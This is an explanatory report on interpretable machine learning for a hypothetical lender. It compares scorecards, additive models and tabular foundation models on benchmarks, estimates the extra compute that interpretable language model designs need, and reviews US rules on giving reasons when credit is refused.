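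The lender's scorecard is a scoring system, which adds up whole-number points. People often build one by fitting a weighted sum and rounding the weights, but Rudin says this tends to give inaccurate models. A program called RiskSLIM instead looks directly for whole numbers $b_j$ between −10 and 10 that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\sum_j b_j x_{ij}}\right)+\lambda \times \text{number of nonzero } b_j$$

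Here $x_{ij}$ is the entry in column $j$ for person $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The first part is large when the model gives a low probability to what happened, and the second part adds $\lambda$ for each column used. Both searches are hard in the worst case, like the search for the smallest circuit. But CORELS took less than a minute on the Broward County data, and RiskSLIM takes a few minutes for a moderate number of columns.

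A scorecard changes in steps, and an additive model replaces the steps with a curve for each column. Gao and colleagues give the version that also allows pairs of columns to interact. For a table with $p$ columns, it is

$$F = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a widely used model of this type. It learns the curves by boosting, which means adding many small corrections one after another, and each correction uses only one column or one pair. An invented EBM for loan defaults might treat the applicant like this:

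| Term | Applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −1.5 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 94% | +0.9 |
| Late payments in two years | One | +0.4 |
| Length of credit history | 5 years | −0.1 |
| Share in use combined with late payments | 94%, one | +0.2 |
| Total | | −0.1 |

The formula $1/(1+e^{-F})$ turns the total into a probability of default, here 47.5 percent. Anyone with the curves can work out by hand how a different input would change the result. If the applicant used only 30 percent of the limit, for example, the curve might give −0.6 instead of +0.9 and the pair term might drop to zero. The total would then be −1.8 and the probability 14 percent.

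An EBM is still harder to take in than a rule list. With 20 columns, it has 20 curves, plus a small table for each pair of columns it uses, and Rudin says a person can keep only about seven things in mind. So evidence that EBMs are accurate doesn't show that three rules would be accurate enough.

### Why a simple model may be among the best

Rudin explains the success of simple models with an argument about the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. Many different models often fit limited data about equally well, so this set can be large. If it is large and varied, it probably includes some models that a simpler one can imitate closely, and the simpler one's accuracy is then also close to the best.

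Noise in the outcomes makes the set larger. Suppose a complicated model and a scorecard disagree about 5 percent of applicants. If the complicated model is right about all of them, the scorecard loses 5 percentage points of accuracy. But defaults also depend on illnesses and job losses that nobody could predict from the file. If the complicated model is right about only 60 percent of the disputed applicants, the scorecard is right about the other 40 percent and loses just one point. In general, if the models disagree on a share $d$ of cases and the better one is right about a share $q$ of those, the other loses

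$$d\,(2q-1)$$

With 1,000 test applicants, luck alone typically shifts such a comparison by about 0.7 points, so the lender could hardly tell which model was better.

The weak step in the argument is the word "probably". Noise reduces the accuracy lost with each disagreement, but it doesn't make disagreements rare. If every simple model disagreed with the best one about 40 percent of applicants, the loss would be 8 points even with $q$ at 60 percent. The argument also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the simple model. It does lead to a testable prediction that simple models should do well when much of the outcome depends on things outside the table, and may do badly when the columns determine the outcome almost completely, but in a complicated way.

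A large Rashomon set also means that two equally accurate scorecards, like two equally accurate language models, could refuse the same applicant for different reasons, and the data alone would give no basis for choosing between them.

### Credit files and wind tunnels

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black-box model for predicting defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on the contest's data, and her team won a prize with an additive model.

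*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) repeats the comparison on the same home-equity loans with newer models. This public benchmark covers 51 datasets and 16 kinds of model, including EBMs. The scores below are AUCs. An AUC of 0.80 for loan defaults means that 80 percent of the time, the model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen one who didn't.

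| Dataset | Linear model | EBM | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans (FICO) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Give Me Some Credit (loans) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Credit card defaults | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.981 |
| Use of coupons sent to drivers | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |

On the three consumer credit datasets, the EBM is within 0.004 of the best model, a gap no larger than the usual variation between test splits. This strongly supports Rudin's argument in the lender's case, though a very large bank might still value a 0.004 difference, if it is real. Plain linear models lose much more, up to 0.043 on credit card defaults, so the accuracy depends on using curves or well-chosen ranges instead of straight lines.

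The last two rows are less favourable to EBMs, and some of the other datasets are much worse. On data from wind-tunnel tests of how much sound an aircraft wing section makes, the EBM's typical error was 1.94 decibels and the best model's was 1.07. The columns are few and physically meaningful (air speed and the wing's angle, for example), so meaningful columns aren't enough to prevent a loss. The argument from noise does predict a loss here, because the experimenters controlled the conditions and the columns determine most of the result. EBMs can also lose accuracy on medical data. On a dataset about health risks in pregnancy, the EBM's error score was 0.557 and the best model's was 0.405.

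EBMs rank well behind the best models when results are averaged over all the datasets. TabArena ranks models by Elo, the rating system from chess. The best EBM entry had 1292 points and the best model, a neural network, had 1569, which implies that the network should win on about 83 percent of datasets. But Elo counts wins, not margins, so a win by 0.002 on loan data counts as much as a larger win on the wind-tunnel data. With default settings, EBMs had 1202 points, almost level with two popular kinds of boosted trees, LightGBM (1206) and XGBoost (1229). Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each of which can combine several columns. Most of the boosted trees' lead over EBMs appeared only after the researchers tuned the settings and averaged several versions of each model.

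TabArena's EBM scores may also be slightly better than a single EBM would achieve, because each entry averages models trained on different parts of the data. A lender who wanted one set of curves would have to merge those models' curves or accept a single EBM's score.

When an EBM fails, another interpretable model may still work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression did best at predicting quantities. Symbolic regression searches for a short mathematical formula, which might suit a wing better than a sum of curves. No method led consistently on yes-or-no predictions such as default, and a dataset's characteristics didn't predict which would do best, so a lender would have to try several. Methods that search for the most compact model also took much longer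 to train. Billa and colleagues report that a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which focused on additive models, found strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

Rudin also objects that benchmarks keep the data fixed. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by reading its models, noticing errors in the data and building better columns. TabArena leaves this work out, so it may understate what an interpretable model is worth in practice. But a team that finds a bad column by reading a model can then train a black box on the corrected table, though Rudin's best models for the grid were sparse.

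### Have foundation models widened the gap?

Rudin wrote before tabular foundation models appeared. These are neural networks pretrained on large collections of tables. A lender can give one its past applicants and their outcomes, add a new applicant, and get a prediction without training a model on its own data. *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) describes one that was trained only on artificial tables. With a single pass, it beats every other model on the TabArena benchmark, including tuned ones. A version that uses more computation for each prediction leads all models outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points.

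The accuracy margins are smaller than that lead might suggest. *TabTune* (2025) puts the usual gain over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 datasets. Tuned boosted trees already outperformed EBMs on average, so the average gap between EBMs and the best black-box model has almost certainly grown.

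The accuracy gap seems to have little room to grow on consumer credit. The foundation models that Erickson and colleagues tested in 2025 beat the EBM by at most 0.004 on the three loan datasets. On the FICO loans, very different kinds of model all scored between about 0.79 and 0.80, which suggests that they were close to the limit of what can be predicted from the columns. TabPFN-3 may gain a little more, but it can't predict a job loss if nothing in the borrower's file points to one.

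In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 did better than XGBoost on small diabetes and heart disease datasets but worse on two collections of intensive-care records. It scored 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.759 on eICU, while XGBoost scored 0.819 and 0.792.

Most benchmarks also split their data at random, but a hospital may want to use a model trained only on other hospitals' patients. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets with more realistic splits. Foundation models led on small tables with random splits, but boosted trees and ordinary neural networks did better when the test cases came from new groups, such as a new hospital, or when the tables were very large. Some of the researchers work for Prior Labs, the company behind the foundation model TabPFN, so they had no incentive to find these weaknesses. They tested an earlier version of TabPFN on the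 large tables, and Grinsztajn and colleagues report that TabPFN-3 beats tuned boosted trees on tables of up to a million rows. *Beyond IID* didn't test EBMs, so it doesn't show how they would do on new groups.

Researchers still know little about how these models reach their predictions (*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, 2026). To make the last step readable, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the final layer so that every prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes. If three past borrowers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second one repaid, the applicant's predicted risk of default is 0.5 + 0.2 = 70 percent. This design performed about as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. A lender could see which past borrowers counted, but not why the network treated them as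 similar to the applicant, a limit that Steerling's concept layer shares.

*XNNTab* (2025) builds a sparse autoencoder into a neural network for tabular data. The network beat other interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and performed almost as well as black-box models. These results don't establish whether the labels given to its learned features describe them correctly, a question that also arises for autoencoders in language models.

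### Why pixels are not columns

Rudin accepts that a model using only a few pixels makes no sense. A column in a loan table always holds the same kind of fact, but a given pixel may show sky in one photograph and a bird's beak in the next. Moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel without changing what is in the picture.

Adding up curves doesn't help either. Suppose there is an edge wherever one of two neighbouring pixels is bright and the other is dark. An additive model without pair terms gives each pixel a separate score, and

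$$[f_1(\text{bright})+f_2(\text{dark})]+[f_1(\text{dark})+f_2(\text{bright})]$$

equals

$$[f_1(\text{bright})+f_2(\text{bright})]+[f_1(\text{dark})+f_2(\text{dark})]$$

The two patterns with an edge therefore have the same combined score as the two without one, so the model can't rate both edges above both plain patterns. A pair term fixes this for two pixels, but recognising a bird depends on combinations of thousands of pixels. Words carry more meaning on their own than pixels do, but their meaning also depends on the words around them. Gao and colleagues note that additive models weren't expressive enough for complex language tasks.

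Noise also does less to narrow the gap between simple models and the best ones in image classification. People nearly always agree about whether a photograph shows a bird, so a simple model that disagrees with the best one is usually wrong.

Rudin thinks interpretability is possible for images if people define it differently. Chen, Li and colleagues built networks that compare parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs and add up the weighted similarities. One network labels a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they were based on, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later paper by Rudin and colleagues, extends the claim to the hardest image benchmarks. People can read the final sum, but a deep network still computes the similarities.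 These systems also choose from a fixed list of labels, which is a much smaller task than generating a picture or a letter.

### Letting a language model fill in the table

A language model can turn text into columns of data, which a transparent model then uses to make a prediction. *Interpretable Medical Diagnostics with Structured Data Extraction by Large Language Models* (2023) tested this on medical text. A language model extracted the facts, and models such as logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) made the diagnosis. To measure the effect of extraction errors, the researchers compared models trained on the extracted facts with models trained on the true ones. Performance was very high on two datasets. It was worst on a stroke dataset, where the language model made more extraction errors. Decision trees generally did worst among the models tested. Language models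 are far stronger now than in 2023, so extraction has probably improved, but extraction errors still limit the accuracy of the whole system.

Suppose the lender's language model misreads a scanned statement and records that the applicant is using 49 percent of their credit limit instead of 94. The applicant then passes, and the scorecard's explanation correctly describes its calculation but misstates the applicant's credit use. The mistake is at least confined to a single named entry, which a clerk can check against the statement.

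The lender can also use the language model before making any decisions. The model could propose new columns, such as debt as a share of income, or write a short program of rules for people to read, test and correct. The lender would then run the finished program without the language model, and could explain a refusal without having to explain the language model. The lender would still need to test the program's accuracy on past loans, as with any other model. Better columns may be the more valuable contribution, since in Rudin's work on the electrical grid they improved predictions more than a change of algorithm did.

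## How much more does an interpretable generative model cost?

The lender still needs a generative model to write the refusal letter. Developers of interpretable language models have published the drawbacks of their designs, but in measures that are hard to compare: extra training text, slower training, wider layers, higher loss or lower benchmark scores.

The most useful common measure is a ratio. It takes the computing an interpretable model needs to predict text as well as an ordinary one, and divides it by the computing the ordinary one needs. Some developers report this more or less directly. Others report how much worse their model predicts text after the same training, and that gap can be converted. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over a test text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Madsen and colleagues found that the loss of ordinary language models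 falls roughly in proportion to $C^{-0.06}$, where $C$ is the training computing. If a design raises the loss by a fraction $g$, making up the difference therefore multiplies the computing by

$$(1+g)^{1/0.06}$$

which is 1.5 for a loss 2.5 percent higher and 3.6 for a loss 7.9 percent higher. The exponent comes from models trained on different text, so these conversions are rough.

| Design | Size | What people can read | Training computing for equal performance | Reported gap | Measured by |
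|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | A sum of concepts before the output | 1.04 times for the added parts; cost of any accuracy gap unknown | Benchmarks about 11% below average of peers | Madsen and colleagues |
| Dual-Stream | 29 million | Which kind of step wrote what | About 1.5 to 6 times (converted) | Loss 2.5% to 7.9% higher | Kerce and Fox |
| Sparse Transformer | 5 small layers | Feed-forward neurons | About 3 to 6 times (converted) | Equal loss at 8 times the width | Korznikov and colleagues |
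| Parity Transformer | 1.3 billion | Input to each feed-forward step | 8 times | Loss within 1% | Mack and colleagues |
| Parity Transformer | 205 million | The same | 14 to 19 times | Loss within 1% | Mack and colleagues |
| Weight-sparse | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Single connections | 100 to 1,000 times | Comparable ability | Gao and colleagues (OpenAI) |

In every row, the developers measured their own design.

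### Eight times, or nineteen

Mack and colleagues trained their Parity Transformers on 20 billion tokens, and trained ordinary models of the same shape until they predicted text about equally well. The ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters needed only 3 billion tokens, so the Parity Transformer used 6.7 times as many. It also took 1.22 times as long per token. For the smaller model, the ratios were 9.4 and 1.47:

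$$6.7 \times 1.22 \approx 8, \qquad 9.4 \times 1.47 \approx 14$$

The paper gives the cost at 1.3 billion parameters as "8 to 14", but the 14 comes from the 205-million-parameter model. A version of that smaller model searches for its features in three stages instead of two. It predicts text slightly better but takes 2.06 times as long per token, which brings the figure to about 19.

Even the figure of 8 may be too low. A common rule of thumb is to train an ordinary model on about 20 tokens per parameter, but the ordinary model in this comparison was trained on only about two. A smaller one trained for longer would probably have reached the same loss with less computing. The overhead was lower for the larger interpretable model, but two sizes are too few to show a trend.

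Most of the added computation comes from the extra text. The slowdown per token is small only because the model doesn't store its feature dictionary. If it did, the large model would have taken 3.15 times as long per token as an ordinary model. Making the features easier to describe may also reduce accuracy a little. Mack and colleagues trained a version of the large model with two extra losses for this purpose, and it correctly guessed the last word of a passage 26.4 percent of the time, compared with 31.1 percent without them.

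### Paying to multiply by zero

The estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute covers both training and running them. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI list it among the limitations of their method. They explain in an appendix why the models need so much compute, but they don't derive the range.

The main problem is the hardware. AI chips get most of their speed from units that multiply large, solid blocks of numbers. If only one weight in a thousand is nonzero and those weights are scattered through the matrix, these units still multiply all the zeros. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on its matrix units and about 60 trillion on its other units, which can skip zeros. Skipping zeros therefore makes each operation about 16 times slower, and the team found it worthwhile only when fewer than 1 percent of the weights were nonzero.

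During training, the program also has to calculate how every weight should change, including the zeros, because any of them might need to become nonzero, and it has to store running averages for all of them. A matrix with a thousand nonzero weights out of a million therefore takes about as much computation and memory to train as a full one. Gao and colleagues expect better software to recover some of this, but they argue that scattered weights can never be as efficient as solid blocks, even on chips designed for them.

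In these experiments, training on more tokens improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger, so longer training is not an easy way to make up for the lost performance either.

### Two small designs

Kerce and Fox compared versions of the Dual-Stream Transformer with a "dense baseline". The loss was 2.5 percent higher when attention heads exchanged information through a small readable table, and 7.9 percent higher when the heads were fully separate. But the baseline already kept the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward steps in separate streams, and in another experiment this split raised the loss by about 3 percent on its own. Together, the changes probably put the loss 6 to 12 percent above that of an ordinary transformer, which corresponds to about 2.7 to 6.3 times the computing. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different vocabularies and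 amounts of training.

For the Sparse Transformer, Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and fitted the loss with

$$L = c\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the width of the feed-forward layers, as a multiple of the hidden state, and $K$ is the number of neurons that can be active in each. If $K$ drops from 64 to 8, the width has to grow by a factor of $8^{0.4} \approx 2.3$ to keep the loss the same. This sounds cheap, but a model with 64 active neurons per layer is already sparse. Compared with a dense model that predicted text equally well, the one with 8 active neurons was 8 times as wide.

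The number of attention weights doesn't grow with $M$, so the whole sparse model uses less than 8 times as many weights as the dense one. With a hidden state of $d$ numbers, each layer has about $4d^2$ attention weights and $2Md^2$ feed-forward weights. The dense model has $M = 4$, which gives $12d^2$ weights per layer, and the sparse one has $M = 32$, which gives $68d^2$, or 5.7 times as many. If the hardware skipped the output weights of inactive neurons, the ratio would be about 3. It would still have to use all the input weights, because finding the eight most active neurons requires calculating the activations of all of them.

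### Is Steerling's cost small and fixed?

Steerling's concept layer adds about 4 percent to the number of parameters. Most of the added parameters are in two tables, each with one entry for every pair of a known concept and a hidden-state dimension, which makes $2 \times 33{,}732 \times 4{,}096$, or about 276 million, entries in total. The rest of a model grows much faster than its hidden state, so Madsen and colleagues expect the concept layer to add less than 1 percent in the largest models. This assumes that the concept library stays the same size, but a more capable model may need a larger one to describe what it does.

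Besides adding parameters, the constraint may make the model predict text less well. Madsen and colleagues say that this penalty is small and stays constant with scale. They tested this with ordinary models that write token by token and with diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. For each of four amounts of training compute, they trained models of several sizes and found the one with the lowest loss. They then fitted a curve through those lowest losses.

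| Kind of model | Exponent of loss | Estimated loss with unlimited size and data (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Token by token | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Token by token, with concepts | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

In these fits, the extra loss from adding concepts changes with the amount of computing. With the first pair of exponents, ten times as much computing lowers the ordinary model's loss by 13 percent and the concept model's by 15 percent. The gap between them would shrink and eventually reverse, so a large enough model would predict text better because of its concept layer. That is hard to believe, and so is the last column, where adding concepts seems to make the text itself more predictable.

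Madsen and colleagues give a sensible explanation for the steeper exponents. In a model with 10 million parameters, the concept layer takes up about 89 percent of the parameters, which makes the smallest models unusually poor and exaggerates the improvement with size. For the same reason, they gave the concept models slightly larger computing budgets. The exponents therefore come from different ranges of computing and don't measure the gap at any one budget.

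The best model size also grows faster with computing for concept models than for ordinary token-by-token models. According to the fits, with a thousand times as much computing, the best size is 73 times as large for a concept model and 38 times as large for a token-by-token model. The 90 percent intervals for the two scaling exponents behind these figures don't overlap.

The prediction for the full-sized model doesn't settle the question either. From the small models, Madsen and colleagues predicted that Steerling would have a loss of 2.61 nats, but the actual loss was 2.72. The difference of 0.11 means that Steerling gave the correct tokens about 10 percent less probability than expected. On the slope fitted to the small models, it performed as if it had been trained with a little over half the compute it used, and the shortfall is larger if the curve flattens. The prediction was much closer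 than a straight-line forecast, which missed by 0.47. But a miss of 0.11 is about 4 percent of the loss, enough to hide a penalty as large as the Dual-Stream Transformer's 2.5 percent. The result also shows how predictable an interpretable model is rather than how it compares with an ordinary one.

The claim leaves out the possibility that switching to diffusion may make a model worse. Steerling's input attribution relies on diffusion, so any such drop in quality would also be a result of making the model interpretable. Madsen and colleagues compared diffusion models only with each other, because the loss they report for diffusion is an upper bound and can't be compared directly with the loss of a token-by-token model.

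So there is no sign in these experiments that the penalty grows with scale, which is encouraging, but its size is still unknown.

### Benchmarks against other people's models

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling comes within about 10 percent of similar-sized open models trained on 2 to 16 times as much computing. It averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, about 11 percent below the six other models' average of 57.8, so the figure is roughly right. The gap varies a lot by model. Steerling scored higher than Llama 2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3), but about 16 points lower than OLMo 2 7B (67.3).

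The gap is wider for the version that follows instructions, the one the lender would use. It averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks, 26 percent below the 45.4 average of the five models in that comparison. This time DeepSeek 7B outscored it too.

It's unclear how much of this is due to interpretability, because the models also differ in training text, amount of computing and recipe. Steerling's developers made some ordinary mistakes, such as using too little mathematics and code and masking too many words late in training, and mid-training only partly made up for them. LLaDA 8B, the only other diffusion model in the comparison, scored 61.8 before instruction training and 54.7 after it, so diffusion alone can't explain the low scores. An 8-billion-parameter copy of Steerling, trained on the same text without the concept layer, would be a much better comparison.

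### A cheap layer and an expensive network

The figures in the cost table aren't directly comparable because the models make different parts of their computation readable. Steerling's added parts add little overhead because they make only the last step readable. The Parity Transformer makes the input to every feed-forward step readable, but not attention. A weight-sparse model exposes individual connections throughout, which let researchers predict the mistakes it would make with brackets.

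The most practical design also depends on which resources the developer lacks. Gao and colleagues, who surveyed interpretable designs, note that aligning a model with concepts may require extra supervision or limit what the model can express, while strong sparsity can make training harder. Steerling needs billions of labels but little extra computing, whereas a weight-sparse model needs an enormous amount of computing but no labels.

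### Labels, running costs and analysts

Labelling adds an estimated 5 percent to the computing used to train Steerling, not counting quality checks or the work of designing the system. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A 24-billion-parameter model first tagged 44 million chunks of text, which would equal about 2.8 percent of the training computation if each chunk took 1,000 tokens of instructions, text and answer. A smaller labelling model, with about 0.6 billion parameters, then read 1.5 trillion tokens, which equals about 2.4 percent. Developers can reuse the labels, and the share should fall for larger models trained on the same text.

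Running costs matter more for a popular chatbot, because the developer pays them for every answer. If an ordinary model's answer costs one cent, an equally capable weight-sparse model's would cost between $1 and $10. Steerling's concept layer adds only a few percent, but its method of generating text may add much more. In the benchmark tests, it filled in each 64-token block one token at a time, processing all 64 positions on each of 64 passes, whereas a token-by-token model processes each new position once. The difference in time is less than 64-fold, because chips are often partly idle when they generate one token at a time. A diffusion model can also fill in several tokens at once, with some loss of quality.

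The other recurring requirement is analysts' time. In work by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, each weight-sparse circuit took a day to interpret by hand. They also ran the pruning program 256 times for each combination of model and task to find good settings.

Explaining an ordinary model after training needs analysts too, but little extra computing. Korznikov's team needed 12 chip-hours for an autoencoder for a 2-billion-parameter model. If one for an 8-billion-parameter model took four times as long, a set for 32 layers would take 1,536 chip-hours, about 1 percent of the 161,000 used for Steerling's main training. Mack and colleagues point out that researchers who want to save this computing time have to study only a few layers and may miss something.

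### A budget for a $10 million model

Suppose an ordinary model costs $10 million to train, and the lender wants explanations of 50 behaviours. An analyst costs $1,000 a day and spends a day on each attempt. With an ordinary model, assume that one attempt in four succeeds, which is about how often Anthropic's attribution graphs gave satisfying insight. The lender then needs 200 days of work, or $0.2 million. Applying the published ratios to the training cost gives the following budget:

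| Approach | Training | Other one-off costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, analysed afterwards | $10 million | $0.3 million for autoencoders and analysts |
| Steerling's design | $10.4 million, plus the cost of any accuracy gap | Up to $0.5 million for labels, and $0.3 million to analyse the layers below |
| Dual-Stream | $15 million to $63 million | Up to $0.2 million for analysts |
| Sparse Transformer | $30 million to $57 million | Up to $0.2 million for analysts |
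| Parity Transformer | $80 million | Up to $0.2 million for analysts |
| Weight-sparse model | $1 billion to $10 billion | $0.05 million for analysts, if every attempt succeeds |

The unknown gap could easily be the largest item in Steerling's row. If the concept layer raised the loss by 2.5 percent, offsetting that increase would bring the training cost to about $16 million.

Savings on analysts don't justify the heavier designs. The extra $70 million for a Parity Transformer would pay 280 analysts for a year. That expense makes sense only if the lender needs something that analysts can't get from an ordinary model at any reasonable price, such as assurance that no hidden information reaches a feed-forward step. A fairer comparison would use the same questions for both kinds of model and count only explanations that correctly predict the model's behaviour on new files. The one-in-four success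 rate may be far too high for a dense model under that test.

The lender could also keep the budget at $10 million and accept a weaker model. The Parity Transformer would then perform like an ordinary model that cost about $1.2 million, and the weight-sparse model like one that cost between $10,000 and $100,000. A weaker model may be enough for some jobs. If an ordinary $100,000 model can write acceptable refusal letters, a Parity Transformer of the same quality would cost about $800,000, which a large bank might be willing to pay.

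### From thirteen chip-hours to the frontier

These budgets are far larger than those of the training runs behind the estimates. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million buys about 31 times the chip time of Steerling's main training run. The ordinary model used to calculate the Parity Transformer's factor of 8 needed only about 13 chip-hours at the measured speed, which would cost $26. Nobody knows whether the factor would still be 8 in a run several hundred thousand times as expensive. The weight-sparse figure also comes from very small models.

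Giving Steerling the long reinforcement learning that frontier models get might also move information out of its named concepts, and preventing that would add to the cost.

The supply of text may limit the Parity Transformer more than money does. If an ordinary model learns from 15 trillion tokens and the ratio of 6.7 still holds, an equally good Parity Transformer would need about 100 trillion. Its developer might have to train on the same text several times, and the experiments so far don't show how much that would help.

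## What explanations do current rules require?

Whether a bank needs interpretability depends partly on what the law requires it to explain. The rules in place in December 2026 impose three kinds of requirement. Some require reasons for a decision, such as why the bank refused an applicant. Others require information about a system, such as what it can do and where it tends to fail. Supervisors mostly want evidence of control, such as logs, tests and a person who can stop the system. A bank may have excellent documentation and complete logs and still be unable to give an applicant a true reason for its decision.

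### A drafted refusal

Suppose a bank's language model reads each loan application and drafts a decision with reasons, and a loan officer then approves, edits or rejects the draft. One applicant uses 94 percent of her credit limit and has one late payment, and the draft recommends refusing her loan because of high card balances. To check this reason, the bank changes the facts in her file and runs the model 200 times on each version. The numbers are invented.

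| Version of the file | Drafts that recommend refusal |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 188 of 200 |
| 45% of the limit in use instead of 94% | 31 of 200 |
| No late payment instead of one | 171 of 200 |
| Both changes | 12 of 200 |

The stated reason passes the test because lower balances would have changed most of the recommendations, while a clean payment record would have changed few. This is a post-hoc explanation.

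The bank could also have a scorecard make the decision and use the model only to write the letter, or it could send out the model's decision without review. The legal position depends more on the arrangement than on the kind of explanation.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a bank must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones, so the bank can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

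According to the CFPB's official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". They must therefore be faithful, but they need to cover very little of what the model does. The bank need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can cite "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. The CFPB also considers more than four reasons unlikely to help. For this applicant, "share of credit limit in use" and "late payment" would probably be enough, and the bank would not have to trace the model's internal circuits.

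It is harder to establish whose reasons the letter should give. In a scoring system, they must come from the factors scored. In what the regulation calls a judgmental system, they must come from the factors that the person making the decision actually reviewed. Many lenders combine the two, and then the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed:

- If the scorecard refuses the applicant, the letter must cite factors on the scorecard.
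- If she passes the scorecard and an officer then refuses her, the letter must cite what the officer reviewed, even where the scorecard had already counted the same facts.
- If her score falls in a grey band and an officer refuses her after a review, the letter must draw on both.

When the language model only writes the letter, the bank does not have to explain the model. It needs only to compare the letter with the scorecard and correct the letter if they disagree.

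A decision drafted by a model fits neither category well. An officer who studies the file and forms a view is making a judgmental decision, and the draft is much like a memo from a colleague. But an officer who reviews 300 drafts in an eight-hour day spends 96 seconds on each. The factors "actually considered" are then presumably the model's, and the bank needs something like the 200-run test to identify them. The interpretation doesn't address this situation, so a court would have to decide how much review is enough.

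The rule also doesn't set an acceptable error rate. If the bank's stated reasons are right for 950 of 1,000 refused applicants, the other 50 have received wrong ones. Regulation B excuses inadvertent errors, meaning mechanical, electronic or clerical mistakes that happen despite reasonable precautions, but a bank that had measured a 5 percent error rate and carried on would have trouble using that excuse.

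### Two circulars that no longer stand

The CFPB once told creditors, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), that they could not use an algorithm so complex that they were unable to give specific and accurate reasons. Failing to understand their own model was no defence. In an endnote, the bureau described post-hoc explanations as approximations whose accuracy creditors must be able to validate, and added that this "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

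The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covers vague reasons that lenders give for denying or cutting credit. If an algorithm denied someone credit because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague. If a bank cut a customer's credit line because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably also be too vague, and the bank would need to give details such as the type of shop.

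The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The withdrawal notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, describes the step as "not necessarily final", but the bureau decided not to enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has advised consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court.

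The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circulars were policy statements that created no duties of their own, and much of their content repeated rules that remain in force.

| Point in the circulars | What supports it now |
|---|---|
| Complex models get no exemption from giving reasons | Regulation B contains no such exemption |
| Reasons must describe the factors actually used | The official interpretation |
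| Ticking the nearest reason on a sample form is not enough | The official comments on the sample forms |
| Creditors must validate post-hoc explanations | Only an inference from the accuracy requirement |
| "Insufficient projected income" can't stand in for a profession | Only an inference from the specificity requirement |

Later changes to Regulation B also left the notices unchanged. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three amendments that took effect on July 21, 2026, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal. The largest ended liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a policy that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group.

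### What bank supervisors want to see

On April 17, 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic models, which a footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls "novel and rapidly evolving." *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, confirms the exclusion.

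The guidance therefore covers a bank's statistical scorecard but not the language model that drafts its loan decisions. Even for the scorecard, it requires little explanation. It mentions "interpretability measures" as one practical way to check that a model is sound, alongside comparison with other models. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

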